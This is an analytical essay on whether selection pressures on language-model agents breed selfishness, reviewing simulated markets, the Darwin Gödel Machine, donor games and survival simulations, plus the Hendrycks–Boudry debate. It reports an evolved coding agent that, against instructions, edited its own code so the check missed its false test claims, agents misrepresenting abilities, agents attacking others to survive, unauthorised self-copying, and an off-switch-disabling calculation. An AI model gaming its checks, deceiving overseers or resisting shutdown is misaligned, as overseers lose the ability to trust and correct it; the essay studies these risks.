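Singh's simulated agents could value only what their designers had made available. Agents built on large language models start with a much wider range of things they could value, because the model has learned from human writing about almost everything people want. Such an agent consists of the model, a prompt that tells it what to do, and code that lets it act. Researchers have begun to vary, select and copy these agents, mostly changing the prompts or the code rather than the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

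This makes it harder than it was with the robots to tell whether selection produced a behavior. An agent may share food because earlier sharers left more descendants, or because the people in the texts it learned from share food. The language model usually writes the mutations as well, so a population can become kinder because the model tends to add kind words when it rewrites a prompt. Waibel's robots began with random genomes, and the computer flipped their bits at random, so neither human texts nor biased mutations could account for their sharing.

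### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran an experiment that can separate selection from biased rewriting. Each population had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In every round the agents had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each problem.

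Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it. The new agent's prompt was Claude's rewrite of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

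The first agents did badly in both markets. They answered 37% of the problems correctly, so in the first market, where errors cost money, they lost an average of 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 units per round. They wrote about 309 tokens per problem, so in the second market, where writing cost money, they lost an average of 209. A typical agent would go bankrupt in the fifth round in either market. To break even, it needed to answer 80% of the problems correctly in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens per problem in the second.

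In a third condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Writing costs money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
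| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points even when survival was random, probably because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance (*p* = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). But if the rise is real, rewriting alone could explain about half of the 57-point gain in the market that punished errors. The evidence for selection is clearer in the other market, where accuracy and token use both fell even though rewriting seemed to push them up. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened under random removal.

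Selection for brevity also made the agents less accurate, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and were more often right (the correlation was 0.82). Some of the evolved prompts told the agent that it was "a silent calculator" and should show no reasoning. The agents inherited a tendency to write little, but they cannot have been trying to save money or avoid bankruptcy, because they did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory.

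Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model and adjusted some settings after a pilot, including the instruction for rewriting prompts. Their experiment shows that selection can change these agents within 25 rounds but not how easily it does so in general.

### Coding agents that rewrote themselves

In the market, a separate request to Claude produced each new prompt. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents wrote their own offspring. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version makes the change and then tests the result.

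It starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes a new feature.
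3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, which gives it a score.
5. The agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

Only the agents' code varied, while the underlying model stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used to rewrite the code. The experimenters chose the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents could change neither. Each iteration produced one new agent. After 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

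The improvement was in the agent's code, so its descendants could inherit it. Zhang and colleagues tested the original agent and the best evolved agent with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The evolved code included finer editing tools and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best.

Selection by score also seems to have mattered. In a comparison run, the system always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, regardless of its score, and made less progress. That run also had no archive, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection less cleanly than random removal does.

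Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in the model, which sometimes falsely claimed to have run a test. They scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they avoided these claims. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had not fixed the fault. It had altered its own code, against instructions, so that the check no longer detected the false claims. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. Faked success of this kind was more common when the agents could see the code that checked them.

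The coding agent raised only its own score, unlike the GenProg program that deleted the answer files, so it alone gained a better chance of having offspring, which would inherit the trick. But selection probably did little to produce the trick. A language model with access to the test logs wrote the decisive change in one step, whereas Ofria's organisms evolved to behave differently under test through random mutations. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that evolved deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations through a trait they pass on, and a single high-scoring cheat falls well short of that requirement.

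Agents can also become deceptive when they compete, even without selection between them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Since each agent revised itself, the process is closer to learning than to evolution.

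Newer systems change what the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of an agent and all its descendants, called a clade. It could therefore keep a mediocre agent whose descendants do well. This might avoid the problem in Avida, where organisms that never mutated drove out those that would have improved later. Hyperagents go further by making the procedure for self-modification editable, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports. As the survey describes it, Live-SWE-Agent is a single agent that revises itself by rewriting its tools while it works, though its developers call this evolution.

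People disagree about whether such systems are nearing uncontrolled evolution. But as Boudry notes, humans chose the benchmarks in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so it was a form of breeding. The agents also did not interact, and their scores could not favour sharing or aggression.

### Cooperation in the donor game

In the main early experiment on social behaviour, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether agents would evolve to cooperate based on reputation. Each population had 12 agents, all using the same model, and lasted ten generations. At the start of a generation, every agent had 10 units and wrote a strategy. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how much of its holdings to give to the other, which received twice that amount. Agents swapped roles every round and never met the same partner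 again.

If every donor gives everything, half the agents have 30 units after the first round and the others have none, for an average of 15. The average then doubles in each of the 11 remaining rounds, to 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720. If nobody gives anything, the average stays at 10.

Since partners never met again, nobody could return a favour directly. But from the second round on, donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, and up to two earlier donations in the same chain. In theory, a strategy of helping only those with a good record can hold out against free riders if

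*q* × *b* > *c*

where *q* is the chance of knowing the recipient's record, and *b* and *c* are the benefit and the cost. This is Hamilton's rule with knowledge in place of relatedness. In the donor game *b* is twice *c*, so *q* needs to be above one half, and donors had some record to go on in 11 of the 12 rounds. The rule has a gap, however. Agents that help everyone do just as well as those that check records, so they can become common, and then free riders can exploit them.

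In each generation, the six agents with the most units survived. The model wrote strategies for six newcomers after reading the survivors' strategies and scores, so a newcomer could borrow from all six instead of inheriting from one parent. Only the written strategies changed over the generations.

The results depended heavily on the model. Donations tended to rise over the generations among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Results with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash were mixed, as donations rose several times but then crashed. Vallinder and Hughes call the rise with Claude reliable, but it did not occur in two of the five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population must start above some threshold for cooperation to grow, although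 five runs are too few to establish one.

The researchers also ran a version in which donors could give up units to remove twice as many from the recipient. Gemini's agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer. Claude's agents became richer on average but punished only about once in 1,700 encounters. The threat may have been enough to deter free riders, or the gain may have been partly luck, since results still varied widely between runs.

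Selection alone cannot explain the differences between models, because the survival rule was the same for all of them. In the best run with Claude, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while in the best run with GPT-4o they were often less generous. Claude may therefore have been adding generosity each time it wrote a strategy, and GPT-4o removing it. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility but did not test it. They also told the agents to maximise their units and explained that the best half would survive, so the models could work out which strategies should win as well as being selected for them.

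*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) confirms how much models differ before any selection. In its tests, GPT-5 Mini defected 33 times as often as its predecessor, GPT-4o Mini. An experimenter who switched to a newer model halfway through a donor game could see cooperation collapse even if the selection pressure stayed the same.

### Personality descriptions as genes

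In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) ran evolution for much longer, with 30 agents over 1,000 generations in each of 15 trials. An agent's gene was a sentence of about ten words describing a personality. The language model Llama 2 read the sentence and chose whether to cooperate or defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma after each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. Agents then played one another and reproduced in proportion to their average payoff. In 5% of cases, the model rephrased the offspring's sentence to be more cooperative or more selfish, with the direction chosen at random.

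This partly addresses the problem of biased rewriting, because requests for kindness and selfishness were equally likely. Cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. In one trial it stayed near 5% until about generation 300, reached about 75% around generation 850 and dropped to 15% about 50 generations later. Cooperation averaged 31% across all trials. It averaged 50% in a control experiment without the language model, in which genes listed the 16 moves directly and mutation flipped them at random.

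The gap between 31% and 50% could come largely from how genes became behaviour, so the lower figure does not show that selection favours selfish personalities. When the model interpreted the starting sentences, the most selfish one led to cooperation in about 10% of cases and the most cooperative one in only about 70%, so its interpretations leaned towards defection from the beginning. Random flipping pushes a list of moves towards half cooperation. To find out whether this difference explains the gap, Suzuki and Arita would have had to run both versions with randomly chosen parents.

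The agents' descriptions read like motives, but selection acted only on the moves the agents made. The paper lists the same 16 moves for "Values collaboration for personal gain and growth" and "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs", so neither description had an advantage while their moves matched. Agents with the word "caring" in their description exploited a cooperating partner in 25% of rounds, one of the highest rates for any common word. An evolved description is therefore poor evidence of what drive, if any, was selected.

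*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to larger groups. Three newer models wrote 9,216 strategies in advance, half when prompted to be collective and half when prompted to be selfish. Each of 512 simulated users had a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users whose agents earned more. In larger groups, the selfish attitude took over and everyone did badly.

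Group size matters in one of their games because a contributor gives up 1 point and the whole group shares 2. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The agents could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so they could not use reputation. The result fits the earlier experiments in which helping died out among unrelated robots. But users copied only the label, such as "Claude, selfish", so selection could make an existing disposition more common without creating a new one.

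### Survival behaviour without inheritance

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that gather food on a grid. Agents lost energy with every step and died when it ran out. They could share energy, kill other agents to take their energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

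The study shows dispositions that the models already had, not ones produced by selection. Its agents reproduced and died, as in an evolution experiment, but within each experiment they all had the same model and the same standing instructions. Parents therefore had no heritable differences for selection to act on, however many generations passed.

To test these dispositions directly, Masumori and Ikegami put two nearly starving agents side by side with no food. They sometimes added one sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game. In another test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would kill it.

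| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
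| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

The sharing column shows results for the version without the extra sentence. When there was a safe route to the treasure, every model except GPT-4o mini obeyed in all trials.

All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the added sentence and in one of six with it, a difference that could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.08). The paper also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and both walked into the poison when told to.

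Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which contains a lot of reasoning about survival. They still call it a genuine survival instinct, partly because GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game. That result could also mean that the model was producing what a character in the prompted situation would do. A tendency that one sentence can largely remove is hardly a drive. Before attacking, the agents sometimes wrote that they needed energy to survive. This is some evidence that they represented a goal, but a model trained on stories could write the same words without one.

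*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar simulation and calls the training data a kind of "genetic memory". In one version, all agents survived but had to compete for mates, and attacks disappeared. The paper attributes all the behaviour in its simulations to the pretrained model's response to the situation, so the disappearance of attacks is not evidence that peaceful agents outbred violent ones.

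### Separating selection from training

The most useful control for the donor game would let six randomly chosen agents survive each generation and keep everything else the same, including how newcomers write their strategies. If donations still rose among Claude's agents, biased rewriting would be enough to explain the rise, but if they rose only when the richest survived, selection would be responsible. The experimenters would also have to hide the scores and the survival rule, or the model could favour the strategies it had been told were successful.

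Reversing the selection pressure would be a second check. Pilgrim's two markets came close to such a reversal, and accuracy moved in opposite directions in them. In a donor game where the poorest half survived, generosity should increase if selection is strong, because agents that give more tend to end up poorer. GPT-4o's populations would be the best ones to test, since their donations fell without the reversal.

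Neither control removes what the model learned before the experiment. Random survival shows what selection added, but selection can only choose among strategies the model is able to write, and human writing has shaped all of them. Training a capable language model without descriptions of human social life is probably not feasible. A practical alternative is to give several models the same starting strategies and the same selection rule. The rule probably matters more than the training if their populations converge, and less if they drift apart. Populations did drift apart in the donor game, but from unequal starting points.

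These controls could apply to the survival study only if its agents inherited traits. Each founder could receive a slightly different prompt, some more cautious and some more aggressive, and pass it on to its offspring with small changes. In a second set of runs, agents would die at random at the same rate as in the first. If attacks became more common only in the runs where death depended on energy, the increase would be a product of selection rather than just a display of what the model had already learned.

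## Whether the results carry over to advanced AI

Within 25 rounds, selection changed how language-model agents behaved in Pilgrim's market. Whether selection would make more advanced AI selfish is an older question. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day rule the world. People on both sides still argue mostly from biology and economics, although the breeding experiments test several of their premises.

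### The argument from competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that if both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build kind ones.

The first premise rests on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. Hendrycks expects companies to adapt AI agents to many jobs, copy the successful ones and drop the rest, which would meet all three conditions. He also expects competition to weaken human control, because a company that checks every decision its AI makes will fall behind one that doesn't.

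To show why selfishness would follow, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it should generally do better. If it leaves 1% more copies per generation, its numbers grow by a factor of 1.01ⁿ relative to the law-abiding agent after *n* generations, reaching a thousandfold after about 694. That would take more than 17,000 years at 25 years per generation, but only 29 days at one generation per hour. If customers or courts instead punish lawbreaking enough to cost the agent 1% of its copies per generation, its relative numbers fall a thousandfold in about the same number of generations.

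Whether the results carry over depends largely on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the word for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable AI has behaved selfishly, whatever its aim. But the paper's scenario also includes AIs that purposefully manipulate their overseers, which requires goals. Most of the evolution experiments measured behaviour, so they can support claims about selfishness in the broad sense, but not the claim that AIs would manipulate people on purpose.

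The experiments partly support the second premise. Unrelated robots competing for individual scores stopped sharing food in one experiment and hid it in another. But clones helped each other under the same scoring, so selfishness depended on the conditions. Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce cooperation, as it did in ants, but argues that AI development does not provide the right conditions.

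He also expects selection to favour AIs that help their kin, meaning other AIs rather than people. Clune's digital organisms similarly gave to neighbours whose programs resembled their own. However, if every agent in a market ran on the same model and differed in nothing else, *r* would be 0 and none would gain an advantage by helping the others. Favouritism could spread if several models competed and agents dealt mostly with copies of their own model or could recognise them. For example, a purchasing agent might prefer to hire copies of its own model, which would raise demand for that model. Clune's organisms could recognise similar programs only because the researchers had given them an instruction for doing so.

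### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary and inherit their temperaments, and breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, which has made dogs meek and obedient. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise requires only the broad sense, which includes breeding, but his second is true only of blind selection, where nobody chooses who reproduces.

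Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Such a population can still be dangerous, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies may want lethal AI. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

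Boudry and Friederich take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from a few parents and differ from them in small, undirected ways. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rivals, replace whole designs at once and can partly predict what a change will do. But Boudry and Friederich put most weight on who does the selecting, because an intelligent selector can steer a population even if its variation is random.

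Muir's hens are good evidence for this view. When he changed which hens got to breed, far fewer died. But controlling who reproduces does not always give breeders what they want. Sims wanted creatures that walked and got towers that fell over, and a program meant to repair a sorting routine produced one that returned an empty list.

Yet these failures seldom resembled a drive for power. The towers did not gather resources, and the sorting routine did not resist replacement. The Avida organisms that behaved differently under test came closest to resistance, but they preserved only their copying speed. This counts against the idea that every badly designed score produces a drive for power.

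The lack of ambition in these creatures is weaker evidence about advanced AI than it looks, because most of them could not have been ambitious. Selection tends to favour the shortcut that is easiest to reach. A stack of blocks could fall over, while an agent that can edit code may find it easier to alter the check on its work, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The experiments are much more informative when a simple creature shows a troubling behaviour, because this shows that the behaviour does not require intelligence.

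### Whether markets breed for safety

Another objection to the domestication argument is that competition between companies could produce AI that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became safer in a competitive market because passengers valued safety and regulators required it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

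Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI differs from nuclear power. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general AI could go wrong in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich answer that AI's many uses will bring many tests and regulations, and that breeders succeeded for centuries without understanding heredity. In their view, neither difference would make selection favour selfishness.

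Pilgrim's second market, which charged for tokens but not for errors, shows how a market can go wrong without favouring selfishness. The agents kept their own costs low and gave useless answers. Pilgrim and colleagues compare this to the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, but no agent was pursuing its own interest.

A plane crash is harder to miss than a wrong answer, so the airlines' customers had an advantage over the customers in that market, who paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields people cannot check an AI's work or don't bother. Aviation is therefore a good precedent only for AI failures that customers can see.

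### When breeders select for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, draw a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's. People set the selection criteria and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while selection arises from an open environment in "ecosystem" scenarios. But they doubt that breeders would stay in control. Breeding cattle for milk and maize for size doesn't make them harder to manage, but people would breed AI for cognitive capacity, and humans can control other species because they have more of it.

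In the terms of quantitative genetics, the worry is about a correlated response. If breeders select only for capability, the expected change in controllability is roughly

Δ(controllability) = *k* × Δ(capability)

where *k* is the slope that relates the two traits across inherited differences in the population. If *k* is zero, breeders can raise capability without losing control. If it is negative, they lose some control with every gain, even though nobody selects for disobedience. In Pilgrim's second market, for comparison, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points as agents cut 149 tokens per problem, or about 0.18 points per token.

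Nobody has measured *k* for advanced AI, and it could change as systems become more capable. Boudry argues that it need not be negative, because people have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so improving it never selected for the ability to get around people's control. For agents that write code and use the internet, some of the skills that make them useful would also help them evade control.

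Evasion can also evolve without much intelligence. Müller and colleagues compare attempts to contain evolving AI with antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Ofria's test in Avida worked the same way. Any check that misses some of its targets can have this effect if the survivors pass on whatever helped them avoid it.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

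*Evolvable AI* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) in April 2026. Boudry replied there in July with a shorter version of his essay on the paper, and its three authors answered him.

One disagreement is about whether breeding requires central control. Müller and colleagues argue that domestication assumes such control, whereas anyone can copy and modify an AI model once its weights are public. A company may select for docility, but a social platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different aims are still breeders. Medieval farmers developed crops without a central plan, and dog breeders selected for such different traits that they produced many types of dog.

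However, diversity among selectors prevents convergence only on traits they disagree about. Dog breeders wanted different coats and temperaments, but all of them could breed only from dogs that survived and mated. Users of AI may disagree about personality while nearly all preferring agents that are cheap and finish their tasks. If such a shared preference favours a dangerous trait as a side effect, having more selectors does not prevent convergence on that trait.

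A second dispute is about what breeders can observe. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare but catastrophic failures. Statistics support this. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. This estimate also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, but the Avida organisms behaved differently when tested.

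Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, largely accepts that developers will judge AI by its behaviour, but observes that breeders worked this way for thousands of years. That precedent is only partly reassuring, since breeding has often produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene, according to Boudry and Friederich. But Ofria's final filter also relied only on behaviour, and it worked because it measured organisms in the environment where they lived. Developers can copy this approach for common, minor faults, but it is much less useful against a fault that does catastrophic harm the first time it appears.

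The third dispute is about whether AI deception serves any interest. Boudry defines deception as strategically spreading false information to benefit one's own survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing patterns qualifies, even though it intends nothing, because fooling predators spreads the genes for those patterns. Misleading a user doesn't get a deployed language model copied, so Boudry thinks its falsehoods only look like deception and are learned from human writing. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception came from evolution or training, and that AI could use this leverage to start copying itself.

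This reply does not show that current models have an interest in deceiving anyone, and it doesn't need to, because a false statement can do harm whether or not the speaker's kind benefits. Boudry's test is more useful for predicting whether deception will spread, and some cases in the experiments pass it, such as the robots that hid the food and the coding agent that hid its false claims.

Boudry also argues that deception currently reduces an AI's prospects, because laboratories retrain models that deceive. This is true when laboratories detect the deception, but if retraining removes only the deception they detect, it may favour models that deceive in less obvious ways.

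Boudry and Friederich also object that stories in which an AI hides its selfishness from its breeders cannot explain where the selfishness came from, since the AI must already be selfish to hide it. This objection works against accounts that start with a scheming agent, but not against Avida, where concealment evolved without any scheme because organisms whose speed was hidden left more descendants. Boudry and Friederich allow for gradual evolution of this kind but see no compelling reason to expect it, since developers would have to miss the trend for many generations. In Avida, however, Ofria noticed the rising speeds and still needed three attempts to stop them.

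The two sides also disagree about what to do while the question is open. Müller and colleagues want regulation now, based on the precautionary principle. Boudry objects that precaution can also harm people, and cites children who went blind from vitamin A deficiency because of opposition to genetically modified rice. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides are closer on policy than they appear.

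### How AI might escape its breeders

Everyone in this debate thinks uncontrolled replication would be dangerous, and they disagree mainly about how close it is. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in some cases without authorisation, but they acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying also counts as evolution only if the copies vary, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses replicate without mutating.

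*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation if its environment supplies the machinery for running and training it, much as a cell supplies the machinery for copying a virus. According to the paper, a lineage that comes to copy itself perfectly stops evolving. Similarly, mutation rates in Avida fell below the level that would have produced the most progress.

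In a letter to *PNAS*, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Something makes those versions vary.
- Some variants do better than others under a reward, a market or another pressure.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

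Pilgrim's market had heredity, variation and selection, which are all that evolution needs. But the researchers' software created the new agents, and the agents could only submit answers, so by this test the market was far from being an ecosystem.

An escaped AI would also start with the traits its breeders had selected. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay gives the example of feral dogs, which are more aggressive than pets but still wag their tails and are friendlier to people than wolves are. In Aevol, some bacteria-like organisms kept secreting a helpful substance for thousands of generations after the researchers stopped rewarding it. Docility might therefore outlast human control for a time. If docile AIs made fewer copies of themselves, selection would tend to remove docility eventually, and this might not take long because AI generations could be very short.

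Boudry expects a long contest between feral AI and its hunters, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has not ended in catastrophe. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* gives a reason AI might adapt faster than computer viruses. Bacteria can acquire resistance by taking up genes from other lineages. Similarly, a language model could perhaps work out which functions it needed, then find code that provided them.

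### Training without births or deaths

Most advanced AI does not come from anything like the maze experiment. Developers train a network by gradient descent, which measures the network's error on examples and calculates how each connection strength, or weight, contributed to it. Each weight *w* then changes as follows:

new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

*L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error rises as *w* increases, and η sets the size of the step. The process repeats many times on one network, without any network dying or leaving offspring.

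Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, uses this difference to challenge evolutionary predictions about AI. In a passage that Boudry quotes, he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. Selection could favour any change that kept a robot charged, but training favours a change to a network only if it reduces the error, and a tendency to avoid shutdown does not reduce the error if nothing in the training examples depends on it.

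The argument is strong for the training of a single network on fixed examples. It is weaker where a system learns from rewards over long tasks, because a system switched off halfway can miss the reward, and training may then reinforce whatever keeps it running. Developers and customers also choose between finished models, so whole systems compete at that stage, but there have been few generations of them compared with the hundreds or thousands in the robot experiments.

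Drexler adds that many AI products consist of several models that run briefly for a particular task, with no lasting individual to preserve. However, selection needs something that one generation passes to the next, not a lasting individual. Bredeche's robots deleted their genomes at the end of every short lifetime, and their populations still evolved to stay charged.

Training and evolution share the weakness that Sims encountered, because both can favour anything that improves the measured score. The results about misleading scores therefore carry over better than the results about survival, which depended on death being a disadvantage.

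Variation also differs. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, argues that AI systems that design their successors would evolve very differently from organisms, because their changes would be strongly directed while genetic mutations are random. A designer can make several changes together, and so cross the valleys of low fitness that held up evolution in Avida. It can also make a harmful change in a single step, so deception may not need the slow build-up that Boudry looks for.

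Boudry and Friederich find foresight reassuring in one respect, since an AI that planned its own development would not be subject to blind selection. But they don't claim that it would plan in people's interest, and their argument doesn't settle what the AI would want.

### Whether kindness would come too

Designed selection does not automatically produce kindness, even if it can avoid producing selfishness. In his 2022 essay *Niceness is unnatural*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that human kindness depended on particulars of our ancestors' circumstances and brains. Evolution could have produced much the same cooperation in other ways. An agent that can work out when cooperation benefits it does not need to care about its partner, and it can stop cooperating when the benefit ends.

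The experiments with food-sharing robots and with Wang's learning agents fit the first half of this argument well, since helping evolved only under particular conditions. But they also make kindness less mysterious, because the researchers could produce helping by changing the rules. Designers may still be able to supply conditions that arose by accident in our ancestors' lives.

Language models have another possible source of kindness, since they learn from the writing of people who already have social motives. The forum post *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) predicts that ruthless agents would win a competition for survival among equally intelligent agents drawn at random from all possible designs. But it argues that developers are exploring only a small part of that design space, and that the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant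 of a current model.

In the donor game, agents built on Claude and GPT-4o evolved in opposite directions under the same survival rule, which supports the idea that the starting point matters. But generous moves do not show that the model cares about the recipient. None of the evolution experiments can determine whether training on human writing produces such concern or only behaviour that resembles it.

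### Self-preservation as a means

An agent that can plan may protect itself even if selection never gave it a drive to do so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so AI will tend to protect itself unless its designers prevent it. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, has made the same argument with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

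A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an agent gets *G* points for finishing a job, and there is a probability *p* that someone will switch it off first. If that happens, a replacement finishes the job with probability *s*. Disabling the switch costs *k* points. An agent that wants only the points will disable it if

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *G* > *k*

In this example, an agent gets 10 points for finishing a job and none for survival itself, and it has a 20% chance of being shut down. If nothing would replace it, disabling the off switch raises its expected score by 2 points, so it disables the switch if the penalty for doing so is 1 point. If a replacement would finish the job more than half the time, the expected gain is smaller than the penalty, and the agent leaves the switch alone.

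The agent has to know that the switch exists, understand what it does and be able to reach it. Its goal must also extend beyond the moment of shutdown, and the designers must not have made the drawbacks of interference outweigh its benefits. The evolved robots and programs met few of these conditions. Even Singh's agent in the corridors, which did plan, could do nothing to extend its life. The lack of a separate survival drive in these experiments is therefore almost no evidence about whether a capable planner would protect itself.

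Hendrycks uses the same reasoning to predict that many AI agents will preserve themselves because they cannot achieve their goals otherwise. This part of his case could be right even if natural selection never dominates AI development. Boudry and Friederich leave it outside the scope of their paper. In his later essays, Boudry calls it weak and speculative, and says a desire for self-preservation must come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true of a desire for survival as such, but a planner without one might still protect itself as a means to its goals. Boudry's chess example does not settle the question, because a chess program plans only moves of pieces on a board, and none of those moves can protect the computer.

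An AI that can describe a danger will not necessarily avoid it. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always obeyed an order to cross a deadly poison zone.

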